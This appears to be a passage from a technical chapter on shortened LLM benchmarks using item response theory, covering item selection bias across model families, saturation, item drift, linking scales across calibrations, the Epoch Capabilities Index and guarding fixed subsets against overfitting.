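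More agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are more accurate, since fine-tuning might erase real differences. But ranking base models by how well they predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning agreed well with their benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78, which counts against this explanation. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51.

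Train-before-test doesn't remove contamination in the narrow sense, because a model that memorized test items may still remember them after fine-tuning. It also measures how well a model could do after training, while many users want to know how well it does now. The method needs a training set, which many newer benchmarks lack, and access to fine-tuning, which some commercial providers restrict. The study tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning every target model could easily cost more than an evaluator saves by shortening the benchmark.

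### Direct tests of item selection

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) tests how much a ranking depends on items that favour some model families. It uses answers from thousands of models in five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. After accounting for differences in several abilities, it measures how much each item still favours one family over another.

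They split the models by owner (the account that published them) and kept at most five from each owner and family. They used the models from one half of the owners to select the 50% of items with the least family DIF, balanced by subject and difficulty, and then ranked the other half's models on those items. Near-ties are pairs of models from different families whose full-benchmark scores differ by at most one point.

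| Benchmark | Tau with the full ranking | Near-ties reversed, low-DIF items | Near-ties reversed, random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.92 | 47% | 19% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.92 | 42% | 25% |
| MMLU | 0.93 | 41% | 16% |
| HellaSwag | 0.95 | 31% | 11% |
| WinoGrande | 0.90 | 34% | 35% |

*The random subsets have the same size and the same balance of subjects and difficulty.*

The overall rankings barely changed, but on four of the five benchmarks, nearly tied models switched order much more often than with random items. The pattern held when Zheng and Yang allowed only one model per owner and family, left out each family in turn, or removed models whose names marked them as derivatives. The size of the effect is less certain, because when they accounted for ability differently, the excess over random items on those four benchmarks fell from 17–29 points to 8–23.

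Family bias doesn't fully explain the reversals, because near-ties within the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than with random items, and no family gained consistently across the benchmarks. A reversal also doesn't show which order is right, and Zheng and Yang don't recommend deleting the high-DIF items. They split the models by owner, so the same families appear in both halves and their study doesn't test how a subset works on a new family. Bowyer and colleagues tested this and found that leaving a family out of calibration did little harm.

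These experiments show directly that the choice of items can decide close comparisons between families. The claim that selecting for discrimination fills a subset with leaked items is still an inference from the shape of the curves. Researchers could test it by training some strong models on a known set of items, adding them to the calibration set and counting how many of those items the selection keeps.

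## When models improve and scores shift

Evaluators may use a shortened benchmark for months or years after calibration. In that time, new models may be too strong for its items. An item's difficulty or discrimination can also change, which psychometricians call item parameter drift. Evaluators may also change the test setup, such as the prompt, tools or grader. Any of these changes can shift scores, and each needs a different remedy.

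### Models that outgrow the items

Suppose a subset has 100 items with a = 1.5 and b = 0, which suits an average calibration model.

| Ability θ | Expected score | Total information | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 56.3 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 81.8% | 33.6 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 10.2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 2.4 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.6 | 1.34 |

The expected scores of models at θ = 3 and θ = 4 differ by less than one right answer in 100. Adding 20 items with b = 0 would lower the standard error at θ = 3 only from 0.64 to 0.58, but adding 20 items with b = 3 would lower it to 0.27.

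A subset chosen to be informative about the calibration models will usually saturate before the full benchmark does, because the selection leaves out items that were too hard for those models. Even full benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3% and 90.4% on the science benchmark GPQA, but were more than 20% apart on the harder SuperGPQA. The two benchmarks have different questions, so part of that gap may come from differences in the skills they test.

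### One agent over 52 days

Most tests of shortened benchmarks split the models at random, but She and Lin split their production data by date. Their data-analytics agent has tens of thousands of monthly users, and its developers ran the 519-question benchmark 574 times in 52 days. The first 28 days provided 287 runs for calibration, and the remaining 24 days provided 287 for testing.

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions | Kendall's tau, 200 questions |
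|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| Reusing stable old results | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 | 0.85 |
| Fixed subset, strata of difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Adaptive, Rasch | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Adaptive, multidimensional 2PL | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

*Mean absolute error in percentage points, except in the last column. The fixed subset uses gp-IRT to estimate the score. The number of questions run when reusing old results varies, so that row shows the settings closest to each size.*

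With 200 questions, the multidimensional adaptive test was about as accurate as a random sample of 330, and the fixed subset was about as accurate as a random sample of 260.

Rounding probably explains why reusing old results ranked the runs well even though it estimated their scores poorly. In its loosest setting, the method counts a question as a certain pass if the agent passed it in 70% of the past week's runs. This rounding shifts all the runs' scores in a similar way, so it affects their order less than the scores themselves.

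The accuracy of adaptive testing depended heavily on the item response model. With 50 questions, the error was 6.46 points using the Rasch model and 2.81 using the multidimensional model, compared with 4.41 for a random sample. The Rasch model uses a single ability, which may describe versions of one agent poorly because a change to one tool mainly affects the questions that need it.

She and Lin nevertheless deployed the fixed subsets, in sizes from 100 to 400 questions. The evaluation system runs questions in parallel, which an adaptive test would prevent. A fixed subset also lets developers know the workload in advance and compare two versions of the agent question by question.

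The fixed subsets also worked on other agents. She and Lin applied them without recalibration to 299 runs from five agent families with different frameworks, tools and model configurations. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, close to the 1.40 for the original agent and better than the 1.86 for random samples. Across all five families combined, the subsets beat random sampling at 11 of the 12 sizes. Results for single families were less consistent. In one family with 34 runs, the 100-question subset was off by 3.55 points and random samples by 3.32.

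Calibration needed little data. She and Lin shortened the calibration period in steps from 28 days to the last day alone, which had 14 runs. With 200 questions, the error stayed between 1.35 and 1.59 points, and was 1.41 for the one-day version. Stratifying by difficulty needs only a rough order of the questions, which 14 runs can provide even though they give little information about any single question.

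But 52 days of one agent are an easier test than a new generation of models. Both periods covered versions of the same agent, so most questions that were hard in the first month probably stayed hard in the second. She and Lin suggest that the agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on weak models and tested on much stronger ones, the regression that had worked best on similar models was off by more than 13 points.

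Scores can also change less predictably between releases. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive releases of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by 8.0 points on average, compared with about 2.2 points expected from sampling noise alone, and 47.5% of the changes were declines. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new release will score slightly better than the last one.

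She and Lin also measured average error rather than how often a subset misses a decline that should stop a release. A developer who uses the subset to decide whether to release a model needs to measure that rate separately.

### When the items or the setup change

Item parameter drift is hard to detect because the probability of a correct answer in the Rasch model depends only on θ − b. If every item became one unit easier, the answers would look exactly as if every model had become one unit more able. An evaluator can detect drift only when some items change in difficulty relative to others, and has to assume that most items did not change.

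Some items drift because the world changes. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared the answer keys for time-sensitive questions in five factuality benchmarks with current facts. Its drift scores ranged from 24% for Natural Questions to 64% for BoolQ. Both benchmarks date from 2019, so age alone doesn't determine how outdated a benchmark is. An outdated key can make an item harder, and it can also turn the item's discrimination negative if newer models give the current answer while older ones give the outdated one.

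Contamination moves items in the other direction, since a leaked item becomes easier for every later model that trained on it.

A common check for drift is to add a few models and refit. *RIDE* (2025) did this for 2,000 items that 35 models had answered. After adding two weaker models, the rank correlation between the old and new difficulties was 1.00, and adding three more models also changed little. But the original 35 models supplied most of the answers in both fits, so the difficulties were unlikely to change much. A more demanding check would be to estimate the item parameters separately from older and newer models and compare the two sets.

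Changes in the test setup are easier to isolate, because an AI model with fixed weights doesn't learn or forget between tests. If an evaluator reruns a few old open-weight models on the same items and their scores shift by more than run-to-run noise, the setup must have changed. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, lists repeatedly testing a panel of such "sentinel" models among the design requirements for tracking progress. He also treats the prompt, the agent software, the computing budget and the judge as part of every result, since replacing an AI judge can change the scores of the same responses.

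Grading errors can greatly change scores, even on arithmetic benchmarks. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) describe a GSM8K question where the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". They report that removing the 8.8% of GSM8K items with such errors raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 80.9% to 94.6% and moved it from ninth to second of 11 models. Even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every removed item, removing them could have raised its score only to 88.7%, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the scoring of the remaining answers.

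For their own agent, She and Lin recommend recalibrating after any material change to the models, prompts, tools or execution system, and after a lasting shift in the results on particular questions. They also advise running the full benchmark from time to time to measure the subset's current error.

### Linking an old scale to a new one

Recalibrating on newer models creates a new problem. If each calibration gives its own models a mean ability of 0, then a θ of 1 means something different each time. Psychometricians solve this with linking items, which appear in both calibrations. A linear formula converts the new scale to the old one:

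θ_old = A·θ_new + B.

Difficulties convert in the same way, and discriminations are divided by A, so every predicted probability stays the same. The simplest way to find A and B uses the linking items' difficulties. A is the standard deviation of those difficulties on the old scale divided by their standard deviation on the new one, and B is their mean on the old scale minus A times their mean on the new one.

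In this invented example, the newer models found item 5 much easier than the older models did, perhaps because it leaked.

| Linking item | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Converted, using all five | Converted, without item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −0.22 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.62 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.47 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.31 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | −1.0 | 0.62 | 0.4 |

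Linking the scales with all five items gives A = 0.84 and B = 1.47. The first four items then all look slightly harder than before, while item 5 looks about one unit easier. Dropping item 5 gives A = 0.8 and B = 1.2, and the other four items match exactly. With this corrected link, a model at θ = 1 on the new scale is at 2.0 on the old scale. The first link would have put it at 2.31, so one leaked item would have looked like progress by every new model.

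Real difficulty estimates are noisier. With 48 models in each calibration, the change in one item's difficulty has a standard error of about 0.45, so only shifts of about 0.9 or more can be distinguished from noise. With 400 models, that threshold falls to about 0.3.

The Duolingo English Test, an online exam for people, has far more data. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, calibrate each quarter separately, with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. They first drop linking items whose estimates haven't settled. Next they compute a provisional link and remove the 10% of linking items that moved most, repeating both steps up to five times. The final link matches the items' whole curves, not just their difficulties, and limits the influence of any item that still looks out of place.

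They tested the procedure on four quarters. The combined difficulty estimates correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to the whole year's data, which would take much more computation to repeat as the data grows. This is good evidence that the quarterly results combine correctly, but weaker evidence that the items were stable, because the single fit also assumes that each item kept the same parameters all year.

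### Adding new and harder items

An evaluator can also keep the scale by never re-estimating the parameters of the old linking items. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues fit a multidimensional 2PL to a first dataset and choose representative items from it by clustering. When a new dataset arrives, they hold the parameters of those items fixed while they estimate the parameters of the new items, then choose representatives from the new dataset too. A new model answers only the representative items from each dataset so far.

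With 100 such items per dataset, the predicted scores were off by 2 to 3 points, and the error didn't grow as the chain of datasets got longer. Choosing the items with the highest discrimination instead gave much larger errors.

The advantage over random sampling was modest. On the six datasets of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the method achieved a rank correlation of 0.94 using 100 items, compared with 0.91 for random items. On MMLU's 57 subjects, there was almost no difference with 25 or more items. The method also needed roughly 100 calibration models to be reliable on the leaderboard data.

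Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order, which tests whether errors build up along the chain. But real benchmarks get harder as models get stronger, and a link is most likely to fail when both change at once.

Wang and colleagues create harder items when they need them. Nine reference models attempt each item 40 times, which sets its difficulty on a Rasch scale. If a new model is too strong for the existing items, a search algorithm looks for new ones that the model passes about half the time, for example by adding constraints to a writing task. The reference models then attempt the new items to place them on the scale.

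The reference models may fail nearly all of the harder items, which makes the difficulty of those items hard to estimate. If the new model is two units above the strongest reference model, the reference model passes an item at the new model's level 12% of the time. With 40 attempts, the standard error of the item's estimated difficulty is about 0.5. If the gap is four units, the reference model passes less than 2% of the time and the standard error is about 1.2. Evaluators can therefore extend such a scale only a unit or two at a time, and should add each strong new model to the reference group before extending it again.

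### Joining benchmarks across years

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to put models from many years on one scale by treating each benchmark as a single item. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which fits the 2PL curve to percentage scores instead of passes and fails. It calls the ability "capability" and the discrimination "slope". The method links benchmarks through models that took several of them, rather than through items that appear in several tests.

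The data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. Setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 fixed the scale. On that scale, the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and gives a margin of error for every other model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability.

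In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Between index values of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI separates models in that range better, but by the same formula a model at 170 would score about 99% on it, compared with 88% on WeirdML. A subset filled with highly discriminating items of similar difficulty is also steep, so new models will approach its maximum score sooner than they would on a flatter subset.

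Ho and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the index. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the method probably overestimates how hard those are. Many scores come from outside sources that tested different models with different agent software. A single number also hides specialization. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

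Costa's August 2026 audit examined two direct links between old and new tests. One connects two versions of the time horizon used by the evaluator METR, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Seven systems had results on both versions. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a trend line that switches versions partway would exaggerate recent progress. The 95% interval for the slope, from 1.02 to 1.39, only just excludes 1, the value at which the two versions would differ by a constant factor.

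The other bridge links MMLU to MMLU-Pro through six systems. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, which suggests that the two tests spread models out equally, but it was 1.31 in percentages, so the conclusion depends on the scale. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer options, and Costa doesn't treat it as a new edition of MMLU.

Both bridges had too few systems to detect small differences reliably. Each had an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Costa estimates that they would need 31 and 23 systems, respectively, to detect a 10% difference if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Choosing systems from across the old test's whole range would reduce those numbers. A developer releasing a new version of a benchmark could run a few dozen varied models on both the old and new versions.

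### Rating what an item demands

The methods described so far estimate difficulty from the answers of particular models, so they have to be repeated as the models change. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by having a language model rate each item's demands on 18 general scales. Eleven scales cover abilities, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with three examples for each level.

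A model's abilities are measured on the same scales as an item's demands. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the item requires 4. Zhou and colleagues report that the demand ratings predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that learn directly from the items' text.

One of the scales, volume, addresses a common way of making benchmarks harder. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't take better arithmetic. Adding constraints to a writing task may have a similar effect, so a harder item doesn't always require more of the ability that the original items measured.

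*Scales++* (2025) uses this kind of rating to shorten benchmarks, choosing items by their cognitive demands instead of models' past answers. This cut the upfront cost more than 18-fold. On the Open LLM Leaderboard's six tasks and Humanity's Last Exam, it matched or beat methods that use past answers. The approach is most useful for a new benchmark that few models have taken.

The rater is the obvious weakness. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) asked ten language models to judge questions from ENEM, Brazil's national exam, whose difficulties were known from students' answers. The models' rankings were useful, but their estimates of absolute difficulty were systematically off and depended on the prompt. Switching to a newer rater could therefore shift the whole scale, so an evaluator should either keep the old rater or have the new one rerate some of the same items.

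Predicting an item's difficulty from its text also works better for some items than others. Truong and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.77 for reading questions for children in grades 3 to 8, but say that nobody has tested such predictions on open-ended or interactive tasks. And although the scales have no upper limit, measuring a model that passes every item at the highest level still requires harder items.

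### Overusing a fixed subset

A small subset is also easier to overfit, even if no item leaks. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of an agent on the same 100 items and keeps the one with the best score. If any two versions get different results on 20% of the items, the winner will score about 6 points above its true level on average. With 10,000 items, the same search would inflate the score by only 0.6 points. Running the full benchmark occasionally, as She and Lin advise, would reveal the overfitting as a growing gap between the subset score and the full score, unless the developer also uses the full runs to choose between versions.

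Hiding the items prevents developers from training on them, but developers can still learn about the items from their scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* describes the Ladder algorithm, which limits this. The evaluator publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin plus random noise, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the best score is 70% and the margin is one point, the evaluator will usually report 70% again for a submission that scores 70.4%, so its developer can't tell whether a small change helped.

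A related method suits shortened benchmarks well. The evaluator publishes one set of items and keeps another hidden. If a model's scores on the two sets are close, the evaluator reports only the public score. If they differ by more than a threshold, which suggests overfitting, the evaluator reports the hidden score with noise added. With the settings in the chapter's example, developers who aren't gaming the test learn about the hidden items roughly 20 times more slowly than if they saw every hidden score.

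Evaluators can also replace items regularly, which makes leaked items useless. But developers who see the old items can still learn what kind of question to expect and train for that. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore argues that evaluators need to hide or vary how they generate the questions, not just the questions.

Rotation also conflicts with linking, which requires some items to stay in use. With 20 linking items and 100 models in each calibration, the random error in B is about 0.07. If the errors of successive links are independent, ten rotations would raise it to about 0.22. An evaluator can limit this accumulated error by keeping a few hidden items in use throughout, never publishing results for them individually, and linking each new set directly to the original scale instead of to the previous set.
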